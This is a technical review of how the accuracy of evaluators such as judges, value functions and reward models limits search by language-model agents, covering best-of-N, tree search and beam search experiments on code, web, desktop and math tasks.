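# How evaluator quality limits search by language-model agents

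## What the evaluator does in an agent's search

A language-model agent is a program that runs commands written by a language model. It returns each result to the model as text or an image, and the model writes the next command, until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit. Agents repair software, operate websites and run machine-learning experiments. By default, an agent makes one attempt, and an early mistake tends to persist through the rest of it. Search is a common remedy. The agent tries several actions or whole attempts, an evaluator scores each one, and the program continues with the best or submits it.

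Chess and Go programs used search to reach superhuman play, but the rules of those games determine who has won. Websites have no clear win condition, as Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) found when they built a search for web agents in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. An agent's search therefore needs a substitute for the result of a game. This substitute is called the evaluator, meaning whatever scores a full or partial attempt during search.

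### A bug and its repair

Suppose an online shop has a function that calculates a product's average rating by dividing the sum of its review scores by the number of reviews. A new product has no reviews, so its page crashes. The correct repair makes the function return "no rating" when there are no reviews. A tempting but wrong repair returns zero, which stops the crash but makes every new product look like the worst-rated item in the shop. The developers check for this mistake with tests hidden from the agent, and the agent's patch (its set of edits) counts as correct only if it passes them.

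An agent might open the file, reproduce the crash, edit the function and rerun the tests it can see. These actions and their results form a trajectory, or a partial trajectory if the agent hasn't finished. The language model that proposes the actions is called the generator. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H), where the state s_t is the history of the interaction so far and the action a_t is any text the model produces, such as a code edit or a tool call. The generator draws each action at random from a distribution that depends on the task and on s_t, so the same task and state can lead to different actions, which gives the search options to choose from.

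### The search loop

Best-first search keeps a list of partial trajectories that it could still extend, called the frontier, and always works on the most promising one:

1. Take the partial trajectory with the highest score.
2. Have the generator propose several next actions from there.
3. Execute each action.
4. Score each trajectory that results.
5. If a score reaches a preset threshold, or the budget runs out, stop and submit the best-scored trajectory. Otherwise return to step 1, which may mean going back to an older branch.

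Koh and colleagues ran a version of this loop on simulated shopping, forum and classified-ad sites, with up to five actions per state, a depth of five and a budget of twenty states. Going back is slow on a website because the program has to reset the site and replay the recorded actions. They therefore changed step 4 so that a new state joins the frontier with its parent's score and gets its own only when the search reaches it. As a result, a wrong score for one state also sets the priority of all its children.

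In the shop example, the agent has reproduced the crash, and the generator proposes either editing the code to return zero or first reading the code that displays ratings. The evaluator gives the edit 0.7, because the crash is gone, and the reading 0.5, so the search continues from the edit. The next action runs the visible tests, which pass. The score rises to 0.93, above the threshold of 0.9, so the search stops and submits the patch. The developers' tests then reject it, even though every step of the loop worked as designed. Reading the display code would have shown that the page already has a "no rating" label.

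### What one wrong score does

The score settles what to extend, what to drop, when to stop and what to submit, and an error does different damage at each.

The search extends an overrated trajectory first. It can often recover, because later scores can fall and send it back to a branch it had passed over. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), on an agent that answers questions about code, describes how this usually happens. A misleading search result gets a high score, the agent continues down that path and collects more unhelpful evidence, and it backtracks late. In a minority of cases it ends on the wrong path. Some systems let the score decide even more of what the agent does. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), the agent answers if the score is above the threshold, tries another direction if the score is no better than the parent's, and goes deeper if the score is in between. Models tend to overrate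 their own mediocre steps, so this system has them estimate the change since the previous step.

Dropping a branch is harsher than postponing it. Plain best-first search discards nothing, though a low-scored branch still waiting when the budget ends is effectively lost. Beam search extends several partial trajectories at once and keeps only the highest-scored at each step. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, illustrate the danger with a puzzle in which 4, 7, 8 and 8 must be combined to make 24. Three first moves leave {7, 8, 12}, {7, 8, 2} and {4, 7, 1}, with average evaluator scores of 82, 80 and 76. Only the last can reach 24 (7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24), so a rule that keeps the top two discards the solution. Averaging repeated scores removes random noise, but it doesn't help if the evaluator consistently scores the wrong branch higher. The paper's remedy keeps the scores unchanged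 and drops a candidate only when it trails the leader by more than a margin fitted on earlier tasks.

One inflated score can make an agent stop searching too early. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a machine-learning contest in which the agent had to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer. A bug in the agent's own scoring code mixed up names and numbers, so an unremarkable model received a perfect prediction error of exactly 0.0. A greedy search would treat that model as the best possible solution and stop exploring. Underrating a correct patch is less harmful, because the search continues and wastes computation, but the patch can still be ranked first at the end.

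The agent's last step is to submit the patch with the highest score, so a mistake there can't be corrected. If that patch is wrong, the user receives a wrong patch even when the search tree contains a correct one.

### Best-of-N, where the score acts once

In the simplest alternative, the generator produces N complete attempts independently, and the agent submits the one the evaluator scores highest. The evaluator doesn't influence what the generator writes. It scores only finished work, so it can use evidence such as test output or a final web page. A wrong score matters only if it changes which attempt is submitted.

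*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes best-of-N, which compares completed trajectories, from tree search, which uses scores to decide which unfinished ones deserve more computation. Tree search can save a great deal of effort, but its evaluator has to predict how unfinished trajectories will turn out, which is harder than grading completed ones, and it has to do so many times per task. Koh and colleagues note that best-of-N has to run each attempt to the end before scoring it, so an agent on a real shopping site could place several orders before any evaluation takes place.

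### Kinds of evaluator

A value function estimates how likely a partial trajectory is to end in success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the quantity it is trying to estimate:

V(h_t) = Pr[success | h_t, π, B − t]

This is the probability that the agent π solves the task if it continues from the history h_t with the B − t steps left in its budget B. The value depends on the agent, so a half-finished repair might be worth 0.8 with a strong generator and 0.1 with a weak one. Shen and colleagues measure V by rebuilding the state after a given step, letting the agent continue from it many times, and counting the successes. Measuring V along one trajectory took 331 continuations on average, so a live search has to use an estimate.

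A reward model is a model trained to score trajectories. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process reward models, which score intermediate steps, from outcome reward models, which score only the final result. Process reward models give finer guidance but need costly step-by-step labels.

A judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare trajectories, with no special training. A judge can also be a value function, since that term describes what a score estimates, whatever method produces it. Koh and colleagues' evaluator is both. They prompt GPT-4o to classify a state as a success (1), a failure but on track to succeed (0.5) or a failure (0), and average twenty answers.

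A verifier scores candidates for correctness or accepts those that pass. Both a trained checker and the tests that the agent can run in the shop example are verifiers. Kwok and colleagues use "verifier" more loosely, for a prompted general model that gives fine-grained scores. An oracle gives the true outcome that decides the grade, which in the shop example comes from the developers' held-back tests. Researchers use oracles to measure how much a perfect evaluator would help.

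Some recent agents don't score each branch. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume and writes an instruction for it. It later approves or rejects the proposed solution. The model still evaluates the states, but it does so as part of choosing one, which makes the evaluation harder to measure separately.

### Measuring an evaluator

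Pairwise accuracy is how often the evaluator scores a correct trajectory above a wrong one for the same task. Guessing yields 50%. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) call this discrimination accuracy. They also report how often the top-scored candidate in a batch is correct.

Two rates describe an evaluator that only accepts or rejects candidates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Suppose the generator writes 100 patches, 20 of them correct, and the visible tests accept 18 of the correct patches and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. The true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 20%, but only 18 of the 34 accepted patches (53%) are correct. This share, called the evaluator's precision, depends on the generator as well as the tests.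 *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) therefore measures verifier gain, the improvement in correctness from filtering a particular generator's output. In the example, correctness rises from 20% to 53%, a gain of 33 percentage points.

When the evaluator returns a score, the acceptance threshold can be adjusted. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. Its left end, near the origin, corresponds to very strict thresholds, which accept only the top scores. The area under the whole curve equals pairwise accuracy.

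A calibrated evaluator's scores work as probabilities: of the trajectories it scores at 0.8, about 80% succeed. The usual measure of calibration, used for example in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean score and actual success rate, weighted by bin size. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect calibration errors that preserve the ranking. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but a search that stops early only when a score reaches 0.9 will then never stop early. Branches also become hard to compare if they are scored in separate calls and the scale drifts between calls, which is why *Agent Alpha* (2026) has its judge score sibling actions together.

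### Why the top of the ranking matters

Two evaluators can have the same average accuracy but differ in the behaviour that search relies on. The table compares two hypothetical evaluators that rank the same ten finished patches for the shop bug, five correct and five wrong, in different orders. Each evaluator ranks the correct patch above the wrong one in 20 of the 25 possible pairs. The last three columns give the chance of submitting a correct patch when best-of-N draws some of the ten at random.

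| Evaluator | Ranking, highest score first | Pairwise accuracy | 2 drawn | 5 drawn | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 wrong, 5 correct, 4 wrong | 80% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 4 correct, 5 wrong, 1 correct | 80% | 67% | 98% | 100% |

With two patches to choose from, evaluators A and B do equally well. With all ten, A always submits the one wrong patch that it overrates, and B never fails. B makes an equally large mistake by ranking a correct patch last, but this does no harm because the search submits only the top-ranked patch. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for a given task, best-of-2 success depends only on the generator's accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, while success with very many attempts depends on the slope of the curve near the origin. Best-first search takes the top-ranked option on every pass through the loop, so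 it can be misled by errors at the top of the ranking each time.

### Coverage, headroom and the claim

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the success of best-of-N into two factors: the probability that at least one candidate is correct, and the probability that the evaluator selects a correct one when one exists. Over a set of tasks, the first factor is coverage, or pass@N, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of N attempts is correct. With an oracle as the evaluator, the success rate of best-of-N equals coverage. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats selection by a learned evaluator as an approximation to pass@N.

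Headroom captured measures how close a real evaluator comes to an oracle. It is the evaluator's gain over no search divided by the oracle's gain in the same setting. If an agent solves 40% of tasks without search, 55% with a judge and 70% with an oracle, the judge captures half the headroom. In tree search, an oracle that returns only 0 or 1 can identify a finished solution but can't tell a promising partial solution from a hopeless one. A good value function could in principle beat it, which would put headroom captured above 100%.

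The claim examined here is that an agent's gain from search depends more on the evaluator's accuracy than on the search algorithm. The reason, which Chen and colleagues gave in 2024, is that a search that acts on wrong predictions can produce a poor plan with any algorithm.

The main competing view is that the generator limits search, because an evaluator can only choose among the attempts the generator produces, and its choice makes no difference when they all fail or all succeed. Shen and colleagues ran a bug-fixing agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 tasks in every run and 28 in none, so choosing among those runs could have changed the outcome on only the other 45.

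## Experiments that change only the evaluator

To measure how much the evaluator matters, researchers keep the generator, the tasks and the search algorithm fixed and change only the source of the scores. Later studies reuse the designs of two experiments from 2024, whose models are long obsolete and whose success rates are now only of historical interest. One of the two also produced a 90% accuracy figure that is easy to mistake for a general requirement of tree search.

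### An oracle with deliberate errors

Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B, an open code model from 2023, write programs for three sets of tasks. For Spider (400 tasks) and Bird (300), the model wrote SQL database queries to answer questions written in English. For GSM8K (500), it wrote short Python programs to solve school arithmetic problems.

Three search methods used the same generator. The first was best-of-N, which the paper calls re-ranking. The second was iterative correction, in which the generator rewrote its best program for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the score passed 0.99 or failed to rise for three rounds. The third was tree search, which built each program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. To score each addition, it had the generator finish the program from there, scored the finished versions, and used the highest score.

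The evaluator first scored each candidate against the correct answer. In arithmetic, a program scored 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. In SQL, the evaluator compared the first five rows of the query's output with the correct output and gave partial credit for matching cells. It then kept the score s with probability τ and otherwise replaced it with 1 − s. At τ = 1 this step adds no errors, and at τ = 0.5 the resulting scores carry no information.

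Success rose with τ on all three datasets and for all three methods. Best-of-N improved roughly linearly with τ. On the SQL tasks, every method needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy decoding, in which the generator writes a single program by choosing the most probable word at each step. Tree search trailed the other two methods at every setting up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook them. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from best-of-N until τ reached 1.

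Tree search was probably so sensitive because it gives each line the highest score among its completions. Suppose the generator completes a hopeless first line of Python in five ways, all wrong. At τ = 0.9, the chance that at least one of the five gets an inverted score of 1 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. At τ = 0.8, it is 67%. One such error gives the line a perfect score. Tree search has to choose at every line, whereas best-of-N chooses only once per task.

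### Real judges, with and without execution results

The team then replaced the simulated evaluator with language models. Each model judged whether a program was correct, and the program's score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Yes". Most of the models were poor judges. CodeLlama-13B had a pairwise accuracy of 58.2% on Spider and 49.4%, no better than guessing, on Bird. GPT-4-Turbo was the best, with about 76% on both SQL datasets and 93.8% in arithmetic, but it cost too much for the search runs, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

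Chen and colleagues examined 50 of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them the model had preferred a query that didn't run. They therefore gave every program that failed to run a score of 0 and showed the judge the output of the rest. CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird rose from 49.4% to 79.6%, and GPT-3.5's from 64.3% to 89.2%. In arithmetic, GPT-3.5 gained only 4.4 points, probably because most wrong arithmetic programs still run and print a plausible number.

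The table gives the share of Spider tasks solved with each judge. Greedy decoding, without any search, solved 62.3%.

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned as a judge | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B with execution results | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
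| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B with execution results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with execution results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Oracle without inverted scores | – | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Each column is one search method, and each row is one evaluator. In every column, the best of the six evaluators beat the worst by 12 to 16 points. Switching methods under the same evaluator changed success by at most 10 points, and by at most 3.5 when the evaluator had execution results. For these tasks, the choice of evaluator mattered more than the choice of search method. With any of the three evaluators that lacked execution results, the agent did worse than it did without search.

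Pairwise accuracy only roughly predicted success. The fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B beat GPT-3.5 with every method despite slightly lower accuracy. Accuracy was measured on a fixed set of programs, whereas each search generates its own.

The fine-tuned judge with execution results also helped best-of-N much more than tree search. It captured 8.0 of the 8.7 points of headroom (92%) when best-of-N used it to choose among finished programs, but only 5.2 of 13.9 points (37%) when tree search used it to guide their construction.

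None of the real judges gave tree search or iterative correction a statistically significant advantage over best-of-N. The oracle did, but only on the SQL tasks. The team used McNemar's test, which takes the tasks that only one of two methods solved and measures whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. For example, on Bird with the oracle, iterative correction solved 25 tasks that tree search missed and missed 15 that tree search solved. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the difference is only weak evidence that iterative correction is better. In arithmetic, tree search was so slow that the team ran it on only 100 problems, too few to detect a modest gain.

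In the runs with simulated evaluators, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because it completed many programs to score individual lines. Better evaluation saved some of that time. On Bird, with the fine-tuned judge, using execution results cut tree search's time from 385 to 266 seconds per task, but best-of-N needed only 16.

To find out why the more elaborate methods lost, Chen and colleagues examined the tasks that best-of-N solved and another method didn't. Tree search had 61 such losses. In 35 of them, the judge scored a wrong program above a correct one (a discrimination error), and in the other 26 the search stopped before it found a correct program (an exploration error). For iterative correction, 68 of 102 losses were discrimination errors. In 15 of its 37 losses on Spider, it replaced a correct query it had already found with a wrong one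 that scored higher. These counts exclude tasks that best-of-N also failed, so they can't show how often the generator was the obstacle.

Iterative correction also revealed a weakness that did not show up in the accuracy figures. When asked to fix a Python program, CodeLlama-13B often copied it and added an explanation in English. The result no longer ran as code, but it scored higher because its wording resembled the problem. With CodeLlama-13B as its own judge, iterative correction solved 10.2% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. With execution results, it solved 42.2%.

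### A web agent with five evaluators

Koh and colleagues ran the matching experiment on an agent that acts in an environment. Their value function receives the user's instruction, screenshots of the trajectory, the actions so far and the current URL. It can't read the website's database, which may hold the facts that decide success. GPT-4o reasons in writing before giving one of three ratings. Averaging twenty answers produces scores in steps of 0.025, so the search can rank states more finely. Scoring a state cost about half as much as choosing the next action.

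The team kept GPT-4o as the generator and varied the value function on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites whose tasks involve images. The last column gives the headroom captured.

| Value function | Tasks solved | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 28.5% | 21% |
| LLaVA, average of 20 answers | 30.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 answers | 32.5% | 42% |
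| GPT-4o, average of 20 answers | 37.0% | 66% |
| Ground truth | 43.5% | 100% |

The best judge improved results by 12.5 points, compared with 19 for the ground truth. More than half of the judge's gain came from asking it the same question repeatedly, because a single answer is noisy. LLaVA, a smaller open model that could see only the current page, did about as well with twenty answers as GPT-4o did with one.

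Each of the 200 tasks is worth half a point, and a measured success rate of 37% has a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63 / 200), or about 3.4 points. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the 12.5-point gain over no search is 2.7 standard errors of the difference, too large to attribute to chance. The 6.5-point gap between GPT-4o and the ground truth is only 1.3 standard errors, and the gap between LLaVA and a single GPT-4o answer is three tasks. A paired test such as McNemar's would be more sensitive, but it requires the outcome of each task, not just the totals. Because of this sampling error, the estimate that GPT-4o captured 66% of the headroom is approximate. It would be 81% if the true success rate with ground truth were one standard error lower, and 56% if it were one standard error higher.

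The ground-truth result of 43.5% is not a strict ceiling either. VisualWebArena's reward is a 0-or-1 oracle that can't rank unfinished attempts, so until the search reaches a solution, all its states tie at 0 and it explores them in arbitrary order. Chen and colleagues found that in 12 of the 25 Bird tasks that tree search lost to iterative correction under the oracle, it had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. An evaluator that also guided the search before it reached a solution could exceed 43.5%, and GPT-4o would then have captured less than 66% of what is possible.

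The web agent also gives weaker support to the idea that the search algorithm hardly matters. With the GPT-4o value function held fixed, best-of-N levelled off at a 30% success rate after about seven attempts, while tree search reached 32.0% with a budget of five states and 37.0% with twenty. A tree one step deep, with three actions per state, reached 26.0%. Changing the size of the search changed the success rate by 11 points, compared with 8.5 points for using twenty GPT-4o answers instead of one.

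The results probably differ from those on SQL because a web agent learns something at every step. A click reveals a new page, and the agent can turn back as soon as that page looks wrong. CodeLlama-13B received no such information between lines of a program, so tree search offered less advantage over writing several complete programs.

### Newer agents

Later work repeats these comparisons with stronger models. *Agent Alpha* tests variants of an agent that operates a desktop computer, using GPT-5-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of about 360 office, browser and system tasks. The full agent, whose judge compares sibling actions, solved 64.27% of the tasks. With a judge that scored each action independently, it solved 57.96%. The difference is about 23 tasks, or 1.7 standard errors if the runs are again treated as independent.

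A change to the algorithm lowered success far more. Agent Alpha uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances high-scoring states against rarely visited ones and passes each new score back to the earlier states on the path. The usual rule stores the average of the scores found below a state, but Agent Alpha stores the highest. Switching to the average while keeping the comparative judge reduced success to 45.42%, below the 54.29% of a rival agent that picks the best of three complete attempts with the same model.

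The average does badly because these tasks need only one successful path. If one of five continuations scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1, their average is 0.26, and the search may abandon the state that leads to the solution. Switching to the average lowered performance by 18.9 points, three times the drop from the weaker judge, without changing any individual score. This is direct evidence against the simple form of the claim. The effects of the evaluator and the rule are hard to separate completely, though, because the rule only combines the evaluator's scores.

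*Spend Less, Reason Better* adds the parts of a search one at a time. Its agent answers questions that require several Wikipedia lookups, using an open model with 20 billion parameters and at most ten tool calls. The scores below are the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four question sets.

| Configuration | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Parallel attempts with a majority vote | 26.8% |
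| Tree search that picks states at random | 21.5% |
| Tree search guided by step scores | 30.9% |
| The same, with selection that depends on the remaining budget | 38.8% |

Branching without an evaluator did worse than no tree, because it spread a small budget over many unfinished paths. Step scores added 9.4 points, but some of that gain may come from better instructions rather than better choices of state, because the scores also determine the agent's next instruction.

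In the last row, the scores are the same, but the search picks each state with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the state's score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. At the start, a state with twice the score of another is twice as likely to be picked. With half the budget left it is four times as likely, and with a tenth left about a thousand times. The agent therefore explores widely at first and increasingly favors high-scoring states as the budget runs out. This rule added 7.9 points, almost as much as the scores themselves, but the two gains aren't independent, because the rule would change nothing if all states had the same score.

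The cleanest recent comparison is in *Look Before You Leap* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where an agent must find objects in simulated rooms using moves such as "forward" and "rotate left". At each decision, the generator, Qwen3.5-9B, proposes many short plans, and an evaluator chooses one. The agent carries out up to six moves and then plans again. The method uses tree search only before the agent runs, in simulation, to produce training data for the evaluator.

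The agent succeeded in 39.17% of episodes with a single plan per decision. A majority vote, which follows the most frequent plan, raised the success rate to 43.33%. With the same generator and number of candidates, a small value function trained on the search data raised it to 56.11%. The success rate was 50.83% when the value function was trained on ordinary attempts instead.

One household task shows why the vote gains so little. The instruction mentions an apple on the sofa but asks the agent to move a plate to a table. About 44% of the proposed plans went to the sofa first, and 6% went for the plate. A vote picks the generator's most common plan even when it is wrong. The value function scored the plan to get the plate higher, and the agent completed the task.

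Xie and colleagues also varied the evaluator's quality by training it on different amounts of search data. On household tasks with the same generator, the agent succeeded 42.78% of the time without the evaluator, and 45.42%, 52.08% and 57.22% of the time with one trained on a quarter, half and all of the data. The gains were smaller on a simulated robot arm whose control model already succeeded 62.7% of the time. Two earlier methods of scoring its candidate movements raised success to 64.7% and 65.3%, and the new value function raised it to 67.8%.

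### Seven strengths of verifier

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) also set verifier accuracy by hand. They compared seven verifiers on 28 programming problems that the model Qwen3-8B solves sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. One verifier accepts every program, three reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and three use the benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. The verifier that uses both is the oracle, because the same tests decide the final grade.

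The errors in these verifiers are more realistic than inverted scores. For each problem, the team sampled 512 programs and chose a few tests that together reject the intended share of the wrong ones. A wrong program passes because the tests miss its bug, so it will pass every time it is tested.

Each method submits eight programs per problem and is scored by the share of accepted programs that are correct. When the verifier accepts everything, the solve rates that Yoshiyama and colleagues list for the unmodified model imply an average score of 27%. With the oracle, a problem scores 1 if any of the eight programs is correct, and the same solve rates imply an average of about 66%. The programs are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the verifier.

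Most of this gain comes only when the verifier is already strong. Suppose a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts and the verifier accepts every correct program. If the verifier also accepts every wrong program, 25% of the accepted programs are correct. Rejecting half of the wrong programs raises that share to 40%, rejecting three quarters raises it to 57%, and rejecting all of them raises it to 100%.

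Sampling with a filter, voting among programs that behave alike, and rewriting the prompt after feedback all did worse as the verifier weakened. Sampling with a filter benefited from more samples mainly when the verifier was strong. The paper's own method has the model write practice problems related to the target, each with a reference solution, and trains the model on them before it attempts the target. Its performance stayed roughly level as the verifier weakened, and it beat the other methods by 35 points when there was no verifier.

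The line is level partly by design, because the training never uses the target's verifier. It still shows that improving the generator is a way around a weak evaluator. But the method depends on reliable scores for the practice problems, which come from running the reference solutions. Training barely helped on the nine problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. With the strongest verifiers, it did slightly worse on these problems than sampling from the original model and keeping the rare correct program.

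### Is 90% accuracy a general threshold?

The figure comes from one implementation of tree search on short programs. Iterative correction had a different threshold in the same experiment and generally needed an error-free evaluator to do noticeably better than best-of-N.

The 90% also refers to τ, the chance that a score is not inverted, which is different from a judge's accuracy. At τ = 0.9, a correct program gets a strictly higher score than a wrong one only when neither score is inverted, which happens 81% of the time. Another 18% of pairs tie, and 1% are reversed. Pairwise accuracy equals 90% only if a tie counts as half.

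A real judge that met the threshold did not produce the predicted result. GPT-3.5 with execution results had a measured accuracy of 90.0% on Spider, yet tree search solved 66.0% of the tasks with it and best-of-N solved 67.0%. The kind of error probably matters. The simulated evaluator makes a fresh random error each time it scores a program, so repeated scoring would help. At τ = 0.8, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 94% of the time. But a language model that misreads a question will tend to misread it on every call, and a search that keeps returning to the highest-scoring program will keep returning to that mistake. A single accuracy figure also doesn't capture how such errors build up over a long trajectory.

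In web and desktop tasks, tree search has beaten best-of-N despite using clearly imperfect judges. Koh and colleagues' web agent did so while capturing about two thirds of its headroom, and the desktop agent in *Agent Alpha* beat the best-of-three agent even with its weaker, independent judge. The second comparison is less controlled because the two agents differ in more than their search and the tree search took over three times as long per solved task. Neither study reports its judge's pairwise accuracy, so neither provides a replacement for the 90% figure. The accuracy that tree search needs depends on how often the algorithm acts on a score, how it combines scores, and whether the evaluator's mistakes repeat.

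## How scoring errors build up over unfinished trajectories

A search that scores unfinished trajectories relies on its evaluator many times per task, so even a small error rate adds up. In the simplest model, the search prunes its branches T times, and the right branch survives each pruning with probability a. If the prunings are independent, the branch survives all of them with probability

P(survival) = a^T

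At a = 0.95, the right branch survives 20 prunings 36% of the time. At a = 0.99, it survives 82% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that doesn't search. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* uses it to explain why single attempts are unreliable. An agent that makes 80% of its decisions correctly may get through T steps with a probability as low as 0.8^T, depending on how well it corrects itself. Compounding can therefore increase the benefit of step-by-step scoring. An agent that takes a sound step 90% of the time and can't recover from a bad one completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. If an evaluator raises the 90% to 95%, the agent completes the task 36% of the time.

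The agent could also start again. If each independent attempt has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% with four attempts and 98% with 32. A search whose finished trajectories all share the same early steps gains much less from a larger budget, because one bad pruning near the start makes them all fail. Step-by-step scoring should therefore help most when the agent has few attempts.

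### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the same a for every task. If an evaluator never errs on half the tasks and errs in 10% of prunings on the other half, a still averages 0.95, but the right branch survives 20 prunings on 56% of tasks instead of the 36% the formula gives.

Early pruning decisions have the longest-lasting effects on a search, but they are harder to get right because the scores behind them are less reliable. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured how closely a process reward model's scores track the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was weaker on kinds of problem that the reward model had not been trained on.

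Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive a more general formula for a search that keeps only the top-scored partial solution. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. If the search loses its last viable solution at step t with probability at least δ_t, then

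P(survival) ≤ E[(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)]

where E is the average over the possible histories of the search. Each δ_t combines two risks. The generator may propose no viable continuation, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N if each of N proposals is viable with probability p. Or the evaluator may give its highest score to a continuation that isn't viable.

The risk that the top-scored candidate isn't viable depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the evaluator. Suppose viable candidates are worth two points more than the others, and the evaluator adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point to each score. Its pairwise accuracy is then 92%. If four of eight candidates are viable, the top-scored one is viable 98% of the time. This falls to 71% if only one of the eight is viable, and to 48% if only one of 32 is, because each additional nonviable candidate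 could receive a large enough error to score highest. A weaker generator therefore lowers the a in the survival formula even if the evaluator stays the same.

Keeping the top two of the eight candidates raises the 71% to 87%, because the viable one is now dropped only if two wrong candidates outscore it. Wider beams make this failure rarer, but Joo and Klabjan show that they don't eliminate it. The calculation also assumes that errors on different candidates are independent. An evaluator that overrates one partial solution probably overrates similar ones, so near-copies of one mistake can fill the beam.

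Joo and Klabjan therefore pick the set of partial solutions with the highest total score minus a penalty for similarity. They tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the small model Phi-3.5-mini as the generator and up to 64 parallel solutions. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.2% with the same evaluator. In a separate test on 100 problems with another generator, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the version with the penalty lost 1.4%, so the damage from scoring errors depends partly on the selection rule.

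Finally, the formula assumes that any error makes the search fail. But best-first search can return to a branch it passed over, and an agent can repair a bad edit with a later one without backtracking.

### Beam search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether step-by-step scoring keeps its advantage as the budget grows. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, to solve the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. They then trained two kinds of evaluator, a process reward model and an outcome value model. The outcome value model is a value function trained on whether final answers were correct.

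Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of beam search with that of b independent attempts. Their beam search kept b partial solutions, generated eight continuations of each, and ended with b finished solutions. Its coverage was much higher when b was 1, unsurprisingly, since it chose each step from eight candidates, but lower in every setting when b was 32.

On GSM8K, the process reward model led repeated sampling by over 20 points at one solution, but it had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

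The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. Level 5 is the hardest. The training data for the two "unfamiliar" columns left out problems of the level tested.

| Evaluator and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
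| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

With the outcome value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grew steadily with problem difficulty, and grew further when the difficulty level was unfamiliar. This is a problem for search, which should be most useful on hard problems. The process reward model did even worse. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because its training data was noisy and lacked labels for some steps.

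To find the cause, they examined searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step under the outcome value model. They completed every candidate several times (four on GSM8K, sixteen on MATH) and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, valid candidates existed at some step but the search kept none of them. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step.

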